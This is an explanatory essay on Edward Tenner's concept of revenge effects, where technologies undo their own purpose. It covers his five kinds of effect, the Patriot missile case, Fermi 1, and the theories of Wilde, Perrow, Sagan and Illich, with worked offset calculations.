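# Revenge effects: when technologies bring about the harm they were meant to prevent

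## What a revenge effect is and the five kinds Tenner distinguished

A revenge effect is a consequence of a technology, or of how people respond to it, that works against the purpose for which they adopted it. For example, lifeboats meant to prevent drowning contributed to the capsizing of the passenger ship Eastland. After the Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, many people concluded that a ship must carry enough for everyone aboard. The Eastland was already unstable, and the extra lifeboats she took on made her more so. In 1915 she capsized in Chicago Harbor, and more than 800 people died. In his talk *Unintended consequences*, Edward Tenner (2011) attributes the disaster only partly to the lifeboats, since loading and ballast also mattered.

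Tenner, a historian of technology, coined the term and explained it in his 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*. He distinguished revenge effects from other unwanted results of technology. His standard example is chemotherapy, which, according to Merrill's (1999) review, has a revenge effect if it causes a second, equally lethal cancer, but not if it makes the patient bald. Baldness is a side effect because it leaves the cure intact, whereas the second cancer threatens the patient with the same death the doctors were trying to prevent.

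A trade-off also differs from a revenge effect, because in a trade-off people give up one good thing to get another. Tenner gives an example from air travel, which Farnam Street quotes in *When Technology Takes Revenge*. If the law requires safety features that raise fares, passengers make a trade-off by paying more for more safety. But a law requiring a separate paid seat for every infant who now travels on a parent's lap could have a revenge effect, because many families might drive instead of flying, and more children could in principle die in transport accidents than before.

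Plain accidents also fall outside the definition, because in an accident the device fails to do its job. The writer Francis Spufford retells the origin of Murphy's Law in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), his London Review of Books review of the British edition. After a record run on a rocket sled at Edwards Air Force Base in the 1940s, Captain Edward Murphy Jr discovered that someone had mounted all the recording instruments backwards. The instruments failed and the run produced no readings, which makes this an accident rather than a revenge effect. The lifeboats on the Eastland, by contrast, did their damage without being faulty.

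Some writers do not keep to these distinctions. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr uses "bite-back" for any unexpected and unintended effect of an innovation. His examples include leaded petrol, which cured engine knock but proved highly toxic. By Tenner's definition, the poisoning is a serious side effect rather than a revenge effect, because it did not bring back engine knock.

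### How much of the benefit is lost

Accounts also differ on how much of the benefit must be lost. Merrill describes revenge effects as consequences that partly cancel a technology's advantage, while Farnam Street requires that they reverse the benefit for at least some users. The difference matters because a safety device that saves fewer lives than its designers hoped may still be worth having, unlike one that raises the number of deaths.

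A single number, the offset, expresses the size of the loss. It is the share of the expected reduction in harm that fails to arrive:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ expected reduction)

Both reductions are measured from the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the technology, over the same period and in the same population. Suppose that 100 people a year would die in a type of accident, and that engineers expect a new device to prevent 20 of those deaths. If 85 people still die, the device has prevented 15 deaths, and the offset is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. This is a partial offset, since the device helps, but less than expected. If 100 people die, the offset is 100% and the device has no net benefit. If 105 people die, the reduction is −5, and the offset is 1 − (−5/20), or 125%. An offset above 100% is a reversal, which means the device has done net harm.

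The offset depends on the forecast as well as the outcome. Had the engineers expected to prevent 30 deaths, the same 85 deaths would give an offset of 50%; had they expected to prevent 15, there would be no offset. A partial offset may therefore reflect only an optimistic forecast. To call it a revenge effect, one has to identify what response to the device cancelled the missing benefit. A reversal does not depend on the forecast, since it requires only that the harm exceed the baseline.

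Nobody observes the baseline, though, and estimating it is often the hardest part. Last year's deaths are a poor substitute if the population or its habits have changed since. The answer can also depend on which population is counted. The extra lifeboats on the Eastland appear to have caused deaths, but judging the policy of carrying more boats would require counting every ship that adopted it, including any whose passengers the boats saved.

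### Where the idea came from

The idea that actions have unintended consequences is older than Tenner's term. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in the American Sociological Review. Tenner (2025), in *A World of Unintended Consequences*, calls the paper's language modest and its insight both obvious and revolutionary. In a letter printed in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997), Eugene Rosa of Washington State University traced the idea further back, naming Francis Bacon, Bernard Mandeville, Adam Smith and Hegel among its forerunners. Smith's invisible hand, by which people pursuing their own gain end up serving the general welfare, is a welcome unintended consequence.

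A revenge effect is thus narrower than an unanticipated consequence, because it must be unwelcome and must relate to the technology's purpose. It is less clear whether it must also be a surprise. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Tenner writes that revenge effects happen because people and devices react "in ways we could not foresee". But in a 1997 interview, Invention & Technology's *Why Things Bite Back*, he called antibiotic resistance inevitable, which implies that doctors can foresee it. The definition works better if surprise is not required.

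Tenner began with a collection of behaviours rather than Merton's theory, and by his own account he had neither a name nor a theory for them at first. In the 1980s he started a folder of clippings labelled "Pushing the Envelope", test pilots' slang for flying beyond an aircraft's official limits, as he recalls in Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025). He was curious about how people work around safety precautions. He told Invention & Technology that the early buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-taking drivers who used the brakes to drive faster and in more dangerous conditions. He found more cases when computers arrived in offices. In 1991 he left his job as an editor at Princeton University Press to take up a Guggenheim award, which led to the book, according to Penn Press' *Edward Tenner*. The book sorts the cases he had collected into five kinds of revenge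 effect.

### The five kinds

In a repeating effect, a technology makes a task quicker or easier, so people do it more often. Farnam Street describes how better household appliances reduced the labour of each wash and each clean, but standards of cleanliness rose with them, and people ended up spending as much time on housework as before, or more. If a machine halves the time per wash and the household does twice as many washes, it saves no time overall. The household gains cleaner clothes, but not the free time that the machine seemed to offer.

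Forecasters had expected networked computers to make offices paperless. Instead, Tenner found, laser printers encouraged people to produce more versions of their documents and more copies of each, as The Daily Princetonian's *unexpected effects of new technology* (2001) reports. Personal computers made long documents easy to write, but the screens of the time made them unpleasant to read, so readers printed them out. People also kept paper copies because they did not trust backup tapes. Manufacturers had little reason to discourage any of this. Xerox had promoted the paperless office but soon saw that its real business was documents. The number of paper cheques also kept rising slowly for a time, even as their share of transactions fell, because electronic systems created so many additional transactions.

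A recomplicating effect occurs when a new technology overcomes a limitation of an older one, and people then use the added convenience to introduce more steps. On a rotary telephone, the caller had to turn a dial for every digit, which was slow and discouraged long sequences. Push buttons made each digit almost effortless, but telephone companies then introduced extra dialling codes, and businesses introduced voice menus that callers had to navigate by pressing keys. Merrill notes that people may now spend more time dialling than they did before the supposedly simpler telephone arrived. Unlike in a repeating effect, they need not be making more calls, because each call takes more steps. The people who add the steps are also not the ones who carry them out. A company that installs a menu spends less on operators, while its callers spend more time on each call.

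John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had used computers for 40 years, recognised the problem in his own work. In *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth*, his review of Tenner's book, he admitted that he relied on graduate students and professional staff to configure collections of programs. Graphical interfaces and programs that interact over networks had made the problem worse. McCarthy thought technical fixes were feasible, though they might require some standardisation, and he expected companies that adopted them to gain a large competitive advantage. If he was right, a recomplicating effect can give companies a reason to fix it.

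Regenerating effects are more serious, because the remedy multiplies the problem. Tenner compares them to the hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. Pesticides are the clearest case. A farmer sprays a field and kills most of the beetles. A few survive because they happen to tolerate the poison, and with their competitors dead they have the crop to themselves, as Spufford explains. Their offspring inherit the tolerance, so the same spray kills a smaller share of each new generation. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by the same process of selection. Pesticides can also kill the predators that kept the pest in check, so its numbers may recover even without resistance.

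Rearranging effects move a harm to another place or another group of people. Air conditioning cools a building but heats the street outside. In underground railways, air-conditioned trains raise the temperature of the platforms by as much as 10 degrees Fahrenheit, according to Publishers Weekly's *Why Things Bite Back*. Merrill's example of burglar alarms also fits. Over three years in the early 1990s, automatic security systems in Philadelphia produced 157,000 calls to the police, of which only 3,000, about 2%, were real. Answering the false alarms took up the equivalent of 58 full-time officers, who were then unavailable to prevent crime elsewhere. The owners of the alarms gained some security, but it is uncertain whether the city as a whole lost more than they gained. Merrill says only that overall security "may well have declined".

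In a recongesting effect, a technology adds capacity and users fill it. A ring road shortens journeys at first, but the shorter journeys attract more drivers and the delays begin to return. Radio spectrum and internet bandwidth fill up in a similar way. Each driver may travel no more than before, but the arrival of other drivers uses up the time saved. Those drivers presumably benefit from their journeys too.

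### The Patriot missiles and Tel Aviv

Tenner's regenerating effects include a military case, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for resistant pests. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel, and the United States deployed Patriot missiles to shoot them down. According to Merrill's summary, Tenner claims there is evidence that damage in Tel Aviv increased after the Patriots arrived, even though Iraq launched fewer Scuds, possibly because intercepted missiles produced more destructive debris than intact ones. If so, the defence increased the damage it was meant to prevent.

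Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a similar argument to the House Armed Services Committee in April 1991, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Scud-Buster's Effectiveness Questioned*. He testified that 13 Scuds fell in and around Tel Aviv before the Patriots were in place, wounding 115 people and damaging 2,698 apartments. Afterwards the Patriots intercepted 11 Scuds, yet the number of damaged apartments rose to 7,778 and the wounded to 168. Under questioning, Postol conceded that his assessment was purely speculative and that his figures might not distinguish apartments with broken windows from destroyed ones.

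The mechanism is plausible. Human Rights Watch's *Means and Methods of Attack and Defense* sets out three ways Postol said a Patriot launch could cause damage. Debris fell even from Scuds that the Patriots destroyed completely. Other Scuds broke into large pieces that struck several places, sometimes with the warhead still live. Some Patriots fell to the ground, or followed a Scud or its wreckage down, carrying their own explosives. An Israeli army spokesman acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that Patriots had caused some of the damage in the Tel Aviv area. The dispute is over whether the Patriots caused more damage than they prevented.

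In *Why were Casualties so low?*, Fetter, Lewis and Gronlund (1993) compared the damage per missile before and after the first Patriot battery became operational. Their figures cover all of Israel.

| Per Scud that reached Israel | Before Patriot (11 missiles) | After Patriot (27 missiles) |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured directly | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Apartments damaged | 254 | 334 |
| Apartments seriously damaged or destroyed | 40 | 34 |

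Casualties and light damage rose, while serious damage to apartments fell slightly. None of these differences is statistically significant, because only about ten warheads exploded in populated areas and the harm depended heavily on where each one landed. One hit the only empty lot in a densely populated neighbourhood. The counts also cast doubt on the claim that Iraq launched fewer Scuds after the Patriots arrived. It launched more than twice as many at Israel as a whole, so the claim could be true only for Tel Aviv. Even there, Postol's figure of 13 early missiles conflicts with a total of 11 for the entire country.

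The modified Scuds also tended to break up on re-entry without being hit by a Patriot, so some wreckage would have fallen anyway. It is equally doubtful how much damage the Patriots prevented. The US Army claimed success in only 40% of the 17 engagements over Israel, or at most seven. Avihu Ben-Nun, who commanded the Israeli Air Force at the time, later put the number of warheads hit at one, according to The Times of Israel's *They couldn't stop Saddam's Scuds, but now it's finally Patriots' day*. If he was right, most of the expected benefit failed to appear simply because the interceptors missed. Fetter and colleagues conclude that the data do not show a significant effect on casualties or damage in either direction, so Tenner's example may be true but has not been established.

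### From acute to chronic problems

Tenner's broadest claim is that industrial societies have become good at dealing with acute problems, which are sudden and unmistakable, such as fires, shipwrecks and explosions. In the process they have taken on chronic problems, which build up gradually and have no single moment of failure. He gave several examples to Invention & Technology. Theatres once used asbestos curtains to protect audiences from fire, and asbestos is now a symbol of everything that causes cancer. Fluorocarbons kept refrigerators from exploding, a serious danger in the 1920s, but later contributed to global warming and ozone depletion.

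On this view, acute problems get solved because they are urgent and easy to define. Spufford compares a Boeing 747 with a road. An authority can neglect a pothole for years and still have a usable, if poor, road, but an airliner must be properly maintained to stay in the air, so even poor countries tend to maintain their airliners well. Chronic harm is also harder to detect. In the 1950s, shoe shops used X-ray machines to fit shoes, with no apparent catastrophic damage to anyone. Detecting that kind of risk takes statistics and long-term studies, and people then argue about the statistics.

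The examples describe convincingly what now worries people in rich countries, but they are weaker evidence that technology defeats its own purpose. One example, which Spufford relates, is the treatment of head injuries. In the late 1970s, experience of rapid medical evacuation in Vietnam, together with a federal programme, greatly reduced the number of Americans who died of serious head injuries before reaching hospital. As a result, many more people now live with severe brain damage and need daily care. If the purpose was to keep injured people alive, this heavy burden of care is a result of achieving it, and by Tenner's own definition it looks more like a side effect than a revenge effect.

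Chronic problems can also become more prominent while total harm falls. Suppose acute harm drops from 80 units to 10 and chronic harm rises from 20 units to 30. The chronic share rises from a fifth to three quarters, but the total falls from 100 to 40. Tenner allows for part of this when he says that the change may lie in the problems people perceive.

### Reverse revenge effects

Tenner called good unexpected consequences "reverse revenge effects". Rosa disliked both the phrase and how little attention Tenner gave the subject. He argued in his letter to Invention & Technology that people are as badly equipped to predict good surprises as bad ones, so anyone who wants to know why technologies have revenge effects has to study both. Tenner replied that he had to keep the book to a manageable length, and that James Burke's television series *Connections* had already covered the positive cases.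 He mentioned two examples he was collecting for a sequel. German cigarette makers' efforts in the 1920s to bind gold particles more firmly to the paper of gold-tipped cigarettes helped lead to magnetic recording tape, and the engineering of nuclear weapons contributed to the automobile air bag.

Strictly speaking, the recording tape is the opposite of a side effect, because it is a benefit unconnected to the original purpose. The opposite of a revenge effect would be a safety measure that works better than its designers expected because of how people respond to it. The offset would then be negative. If 78 people a year still died with the device in the earlier example, instead of the 80 the engineers expected, the offset would be 1 − 22/20, or −10%.

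Rosa's complaint implies that however many harmful surprises Tenner collected, readers cannot tell from them how often technology produces such surprises. The reviewer in Princeton University's *Books* (1996) guessed that good surprises are probably as numerous, and less fun to read about, and a collection of bad ones could not refute that guess.

### Spufford's two objections

Spufford admired the book but raised two difficulties with its central idea. First, he finds Tenner "tellingly fuzzy" about the line between a revenge effect and a side effect, which depends on which intention one names. For example, Tenner observes that better equipment and sports medicine have made some sports more boring. This is a revenge effect if people introduced the innovations to make sport more interesting. If they introduced them to help athletes win, the innovations worked and the boredom is a side effect.

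The Patriot missiles raise the same difficulty. In a report to Congress quoted by Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon credited them with improving civilian morale and suggested that without them Israel might have retaliated against Iraq and strained the coalition. Someone who considers the political aim their purpose can call the deployment a success even if the debris did more damage than the Scuds would have done. Similarly, the alarms in Philadelphia may have worked well for their owners even though they served the police badly.

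This objection is sound, but the concept is still usable. "Revenge effect" describes a relation between a consequence and a stated purpose, so anyone who uses the term has to say whose purpose they mean. In many cases the purpose is on record before the consequence appears. People put lifeboats on ships to prevent drowning, and farmers spray fields to protect crops. Once the purpose and the baseline are fixed, the offset is a matter of fact, however the intention is later described. The objection weakens the cases in which the author supplies the purpose afterwards, as with the boring sports.

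Spufford also objects that Tenner never finds a general mechanism showing that the biological and technological cases are the same phenomenon. The mechanism is clear for pests, because pesticides create conditions in which natural selection favours resistant insects. Nothing comparable happens in a telephone exchange, where, he writes, there is "no reproductive prize for malfunctioning microcode". He adds that some revenge effects disappear when one examines their stages. Television coverage makes daring skiing look easy because the camera angle flattens the slope, but filming thrilling skiing did not require that angle.

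Tenner offers something close to a common cause. He writes that revenge effects come from complexity combined with tight coupling, meaning that the parts of a system are so closely connected that trouble in one spreads quickly to others. This explains why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, but not why those consequences would work against the original purpose rather than have some unrelated effect. Spufford credits Tenner with pointing out that the consequences do not often work against it.

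Spufford's contrast between living pests and indifferent machines leaves out the many technologies that face people who adapt on purpose. Tenner suggested to Invention & Technology that car alarms may have led some thieves to give up hot-wiring parked cars and take occupied ones at gunpoint. Mokyr likewise groups the makers of malware with insects and bacteria, since all develop resistance to people's defences. Thieves and programmers don't need natural selection for this, because they can see the obstacle and plan around it. Adaptation by an opponent is therefore common to more of Tenner's cases than Spufford's contrast suggests, though not to hot subway platforms or telephone voice menus.

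Revenge effects do not share a single mechanism, but the separate mechanisms are still real. Beetles, for example, do become resistant to pesticides. The lack of a shared mechanism limits what we can infer from one case about another. A measured rise in resistance among beetles is not evidence that drivers will waste the benefit of better brakes, which has to be established by studying drivers.

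## The case that protective technologies tend to defeat themselves

Tenner collected and sorted cases, while other writers started from a theory and concluded that protective measures tend to defeat their own purpose. The psychologist Gerald Wilde based his argument on how people respond to danger, and the sociologist Charles Perrow based his on the structure of hazardous systems. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined backup equipment and extra guards. The social critic Ivan Illich made the broadest claim, that large institutions eventually take away what people created them to provide.

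### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, the amount of danger people will accept in return for benefits such as a faster journey. The target is above zero because people can avoid all risk on the road only by staying off it. In his account, a safer car does not change the driver's target, so the driver uses the extra safety to drive faster or further.

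The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. A driver compares the risk he perceives with his target level of risk. If the road seems safer than that, he speeds up or follows the car in front more closely, and if it seems more dangerous, he slows down. All drivers' decisions together produce the year's accidents, which in turn affect how dangerous the survivors think the road is. This feedback takes time, so the accident rate can drift from the target for a while. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to the right, for example, serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. The accident rate changes lastingly only when the target changes, just as the average temperature of a house changes only when someone resets the thermostat.

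The theory therefore predicts a 100% offset for any device that doesn't change the target, when accidents are measured per hour on the road or per head of population, but not per kilometre. Suppose drivers average 50 km/h and have one accident every 10,000 hours, or every 500,000 km. A new device would halve that rate if they drove as before, but they speed up to 60 km/h and still have one accident every 10,000 hours. The offset is 100% per hour. But they now drive 600,000 km between accidents, so the rate per kilometre has fallen by a sixth instead of a half, an offset of 67%.

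The choice of which deaths to count matters just as much. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a hypothetical cigarette half as deadly as today's. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, so each smoker's risk is unchanged. Fewer people quit and more start, so deaths from smoking rise above the baseline, which is a reversal. But people then cut back on other unhealthy habits, and total lifestyle-related deaths stay about the same.

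Wilde was pessimistic about technical fixes but not about prevention in general. He wanted to lower the level of risk people accept, and the ILO Encyclopaedia favours rewarding workers for accident-free performance.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called it a "normal accident", meaning one that follows from the character of the system and is bound to happen sooner or later. Such accidents occur in systems that combine tight coupling, a concept Tenner later borrowed, with interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine before anyone understands what is happening. A new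 safety device is one more part that can fail or mislead, and it adds to the possible combinations of faults.

Three Mile Island provided several examples. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The same valve had failed before, and the plant had since added a control-room signal to show its position. But the signal showed only whether the valve had received an instruction to close, so during the accident it indicated "closed" while the valve was open. The staff also did not trust the reactor's backup cooling system because it might leak radioactive material, so they vented radioactive gas instead.

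The instructions issued after the accident also caused trouble. During the accident, operators had cut back the emergency cooling pumps because they feared overfilling part of the system, and this exposed the core. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then sent plants with the same equipment new instructions that favored keeping the pumps running. Perrow reports that these proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and that a revision brought them closer to the old instructions.

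Perrow accepted that safety systems and good training help prevent accidents, but he argued that they cannot prevent all the accidents that complexity causes. Three Mile Island only partly supports this, because the misleading signal and the leaky backup made the accident worse but did not start it.

### The meltdown at Fermi 1

At Fermi 1, a reactor near Newport, Michigan, a safety device started an accident. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the core. Late in the design, someone worried that after a meltdown the molten fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that the designers added cone-shaped guides beneath the core to spread the fuel out. Thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point, protected the guides from the heat. Touran (2022)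 dates the installation to 1959.

Two of the six liners came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. Lochbaum (2013) reports in *Meltdown Proof* that the obstruction blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods. In June 1966 workers noticed that sodium was leaving some assemblies 20 to 25% hotter than expected, and by August the difference had reached 40 to 47%. They suspected faulty sensors, so they moved four assemblies to other positions to see whether the high readings moved with them.

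On 5 October, while raising the power, the operators found that they had withdrawn the control rods, which restrain the reaction, further than normal. Some of the fuel had melted out of place and no longer sustained the reaction. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970) puts the reactor's power at only 31 megawatts of heat. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other had melted.

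The liners were a precaution against a complete loss of coolant flow, which engineers later decided was impossible. They therefore had no benefit to offset the damage, and their net effect was a reversal. Their failure was more than a plain accident because a part intended to limit a meltdown caused one. Fermi 1 shows that a safety device can do net harm in a particular reactor, but judging such devices in general would require counting every reactor that has one, as with lifeboats.

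### How a backup can lower reliability

Engineers add backups because the chance that several independent parts fail together is very small. If each of two brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred, and with a third circuit the car loses its brakes one time in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives this example, which is by Jonathan Bendor. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that backups can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, and identified three ways this happens.

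In the first, which engineers call a common-mode error, one fault disables all the units. Sagan's example, quoted by Farnam Street, is a jet engine that explodes or catches fire and destroys the others. He assumed that 40% of engine failures do this. The table applies his assumption to engines that each fail 10% of the time, which is far too high for real engines but keeps the arithmetic simple.

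| Engines | Chance of losing them all if failures are independent | Chance if 40% of failures destroy every engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 15.1% |

A second engine should cut the risk by 9 percentage points but cuts it by only 1.8, an offset of 80%. With three engines the risk is higher than with one, a reversal. As a rule of thumb, when failures are rare, several units are worse than one if the number of units times the share of failures that destroy the rest exceeds 1. That takes three units if the share is 40%, and more than a hundred if it is 1%. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

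*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a real case of this kind. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could barely steer. Downer also describes the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up in 1996, but there the backup was useless rather than harmful. The rocket's guidance computer shut down when the software produced a number too large to handle, and an identical backup did the same milliseconds later. The rocket would have failed without the backup too.

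Sagan's second way is "social shirking". Unlike spare engines, guards can be aware of their backups, and a guard who knows that colleagues are on duty may pay less attention.

The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes more risk because it trusts the backup. Sagan's argument here is similar to Wilde's. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers feared that cold would stop a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets from working. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second seal served as a backup. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers were following NASA's ordinary rules about acceptable risk, and many people still blame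 pressure to launch on time.

### Illich's counterproductivity

Illich's argument concerns whole institutions. In *Medical Nemesis*, his book on modern medicine, he says counterproductivity exists whenever using an institution takes away from society what the institution was designed to provide. A transport system, for example, is counterproductive when it makes people less able to get where they want to go. Illich distinguished counterproductivity from harm to outsiders, such as the noise and fumes of a car, and from declining returns, in which each extra pound or dollar buys a little less.

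He explained this by the loss of things people do for themselves, such as walking, learning by watching others, and looking after the sick at home. Industrial products such as bicycles and X-ray equipment can make these activities more effective. But as an industry grows, it begins to displace them. Heavy traffic drives cyclists off the road, and patients who used to treat their own minor ailments now need a prescription. Beyond a certain threshold, the industry's products mainly make up for abilities that its earlier products destroyed.

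But a technology can pass Illich's threshold without causing a reversal. Suppose a population's health is 50 on some scale without medicine and rises to 80 as medicine develops. If further growth lowers it to 70, that growth was counterproductive, but people are still healthier than they would be without medicine. A reversal would require a fall below 50. Illich himself accepted that inoculation, sanitation and some complex medical services could have a place in a culture that encouraged people to care for themselves.

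### Four mechanisms and what a reversal requires

Most of these writers' arguments and Tenner's cases rest on four mechanisms: selection, risk compensation, stored hazard and added complexity, though none of the writers divides the subject this way. Any of these mechanisms can reduce a technology's benefit, but each needs some further condition to turn that benefit into net harm.

Selection is the survival and spread of whatever a measure fails to eliminate, such as Tenner's resistant beetles. Resistance alone only leaves a farmer with the beetles he would have had without the spray, and he has already had several good harvests. The spray does more harm than good only if the resistant beetles cause enough extra damage to outweigh those gains. That could happen if the spray has also killed the beetles' predators, or if farmers have meanwhile abandoned older methods of control.

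In risk compensation, people act less cautiously because a measure has made them safer. A device that cuts the harm per use by a fraction *r* increases total harm only if use rises by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). If the device prevents 20% of the harm, use must rise by more than 25%. If it prevents 90%, use must rise more than tenfold, so the benefits of more effective devices are harder to reverse. Even in Wilde's theory, people stop adding risk when they reach their target level of risk. They would exceed it lastingly only if they consistently overestimated how well the device protects them. Harm to others can also rise if the extra danger falls on them, as when a well-protected driver endangers pedestrians. Hoyes's *Risk homeostasis theory* reports overcompensation in a simulator, but only for specific driver behaviours.

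A stored hazard is danger that builds up while people prevent small harmful events. For example, unburned fuel accumulates in a forest when firefighters put out every fire. Suppose that 20 small fires would each have done one unit of damage. If firefighters stop them all and one large fire later does 15 units, damage still falls from 20 to 15, and the large fire offsets 75% of the benefit. If it does 30 units, the offset is 150%. A reversal therefore happens only if the stored hazard is eventually released and does more additional damage than all the small events would have done together.

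Added complexity can cause a reversal if the new ways to fail bring more expected harm than the device removes. Expected harm depends on severity as well as probability, so a device that often causes minor faults may still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare catastrophe. The risk of a reversal is greatest when the original hazard was unlikely and the device is somewhere its own failure can do serious damage, as at Fermi 1.

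### The weakest point of each theory

Wilde's theory requires people to offset safety gains in full in almost every case. If drivers give up a third of a device's benefit by driving faster, that is evidence for risk compensation but against homeostasis, which predicts that they will give up all of it. Much of the ILO Encyclopaedia's evidence shows only that behaviour changes, for example that people drive faster on wider lanes. The target level of risk is also hard to observe separately from the accidents it should explain. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that accidents per head have shown no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when the target falls. If any drop in accidents can be attributed to a drop in the target, no accident figures could refute the theory. According to Spufford's London Review of Books review, Tenner did not endorse the theory.

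Perrow's theory implies that accidents are inevitable, but it does not predict how often they happen. The American nuclear industry had already had at least 16 other serious accidents or near accidents, and Perrow forecast about 16 more in the next 400 plant-years of operation, or one every 25 plant-years. But he based this rate on the past record, not on any measure of complexity or coupling. Accidents can also be inevitable without safety systems defeating themselves. A safety system that lengthened the average interval from 25 plant-years to 250 would prevent nine out of ten accidents, even though accidents would still be inevitable.

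Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow also generalized too far from backups. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking, but many other safety measures make a system simpler. A factory can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, and connectors that fit together in only one way prevent wiring mistakes. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling and leaves time to correct an error.

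Sagan's argument about guards depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In his model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changes one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of 15 points. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it comes close to 100%. Bunn adds that guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, so a larger force might even make each guard more effective. He suggested using mock attacks to find out which assumption is right. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a simulation that supported two of Sagan's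 three hypotheses, but a simulation can only show what its assumptions imply.

In the chapter of *Medical Nemesis* on counterproductivity, Illich does not say where the threshold lies beyond which medicine becomes counterproductive. He argues that measures of industrial output cannot reveal it, because they leave out what people do for themselves, and that "only political judgment can assess the balance". People who disagree about whether a health service has passed the threshold therefore have no agreed measurement to settle the question.

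## The case that most revenge effects are partial

Tenner did not share these pessimists' conclusion, though his examples might seem to support it. According to Merrill, he makes clear that people have never been healthier, longer-lived or less dependent on back-breaking work. On this view, revenge effects have reduced the gains from technology without cancelling them. The economist Albert Hirschman reached a similar position by studying political arguments. He found that opponents of reform had been warning for two centuries that it would backfire, and he thought it did so far less often than they claimed. Neither man denied that some measures do net harm.

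### Tenner's guarded optimism

Tenner's optimism rests on what people do after something goes wrong. In a passage Merrill quotes, he writes that disasters bring about rule changes that people may resist as long as the number of casualties seems acceptable. His interviewer at Invention & Technology pointed out that the sinking of the Titanic led to better communication and navigation in the North Atlantic and eventually to safer liners. The sinking also led to the extra lifeboats on the Eastland, but they were only one part of the response. People can also act before a disaster. As a revenge effect grows, they have more reason to watch for it and change their behaviour, which limits how large it can become.

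Tenner's 2025 essay describes the similar view of Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University. Petroski thought that designers learn from the failure of earlier designs, then grow more confident and build on a larger scale until something fails again, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in 1940. He regarded such catastrophes as tragic but necessary for improving safety. If he was right, safety improves over the long run, even though success makes designers overconfident and so leads to the next failure.

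This account fits sudden disasters better than the chronic problems that Tenner believes have largely replaced them. Merrill quotes Tenner's example of petroleum products seeping from small tanks at factories, homes and service stations, a problem that became more serious than any of the great oil spills. No single leak is shocking enough to make anyone change the rules, so people will tend to correct chronic harm more slowly, and a measure may lose much more of its benefit before they do.

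Tenner's main practical advice is to use less force. He told Invention & Technology that just after the Second World War, piling on resources seemed to be the answer to every question, as when people used huge amounts of the insecticide DDT and built huge high-rise housing complexes. He contrasted this with his own back trouble. While he was writing *Why Things Bite Back*, his doctor told him that he would almost certainly need surgery, and a scan showed what looked like a disastrous herniated disc. But his pain had gone by the time he saw a neurosurgeon, who compared the scan with a few simple tests and saw no point in operating. Tenner added that many people with equally alarming scans have no pain.

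He applied the same reasoning to techniques that lose their power over time, such as antibiotics. People cannot prevent this loss, he argued, but if they use a technique only where it helps, they gain time to develop a replacement. However, restraint gives up some benefit now. Suppose that heavy spraying saves a farmer 10 tonnes of grain a year for four years, after which the pests are resistant, while light spraying saves 6 tonnes a year. Light spraying saves more in total only if it works for at least seven years.

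Tenner also did not want people to give up on new technology. He suggested designing a lawn mower that gave its user the best possible exercise, so that people would not ride a power mower and then drive to a health club to use a treadmill.

### Why newness might matter

Tenner returned to risk compensation in the introduction to his 2025 essay collection, *Why the Hindenburg Had a Smoking Lounge*. He writes that some risk analysts have suggested risk compensation may make seat belts and antilock brakes futile. He concluded from car safety statistics that such arguments are "mistaken as general long-term rules", though they may hold while a device is new.

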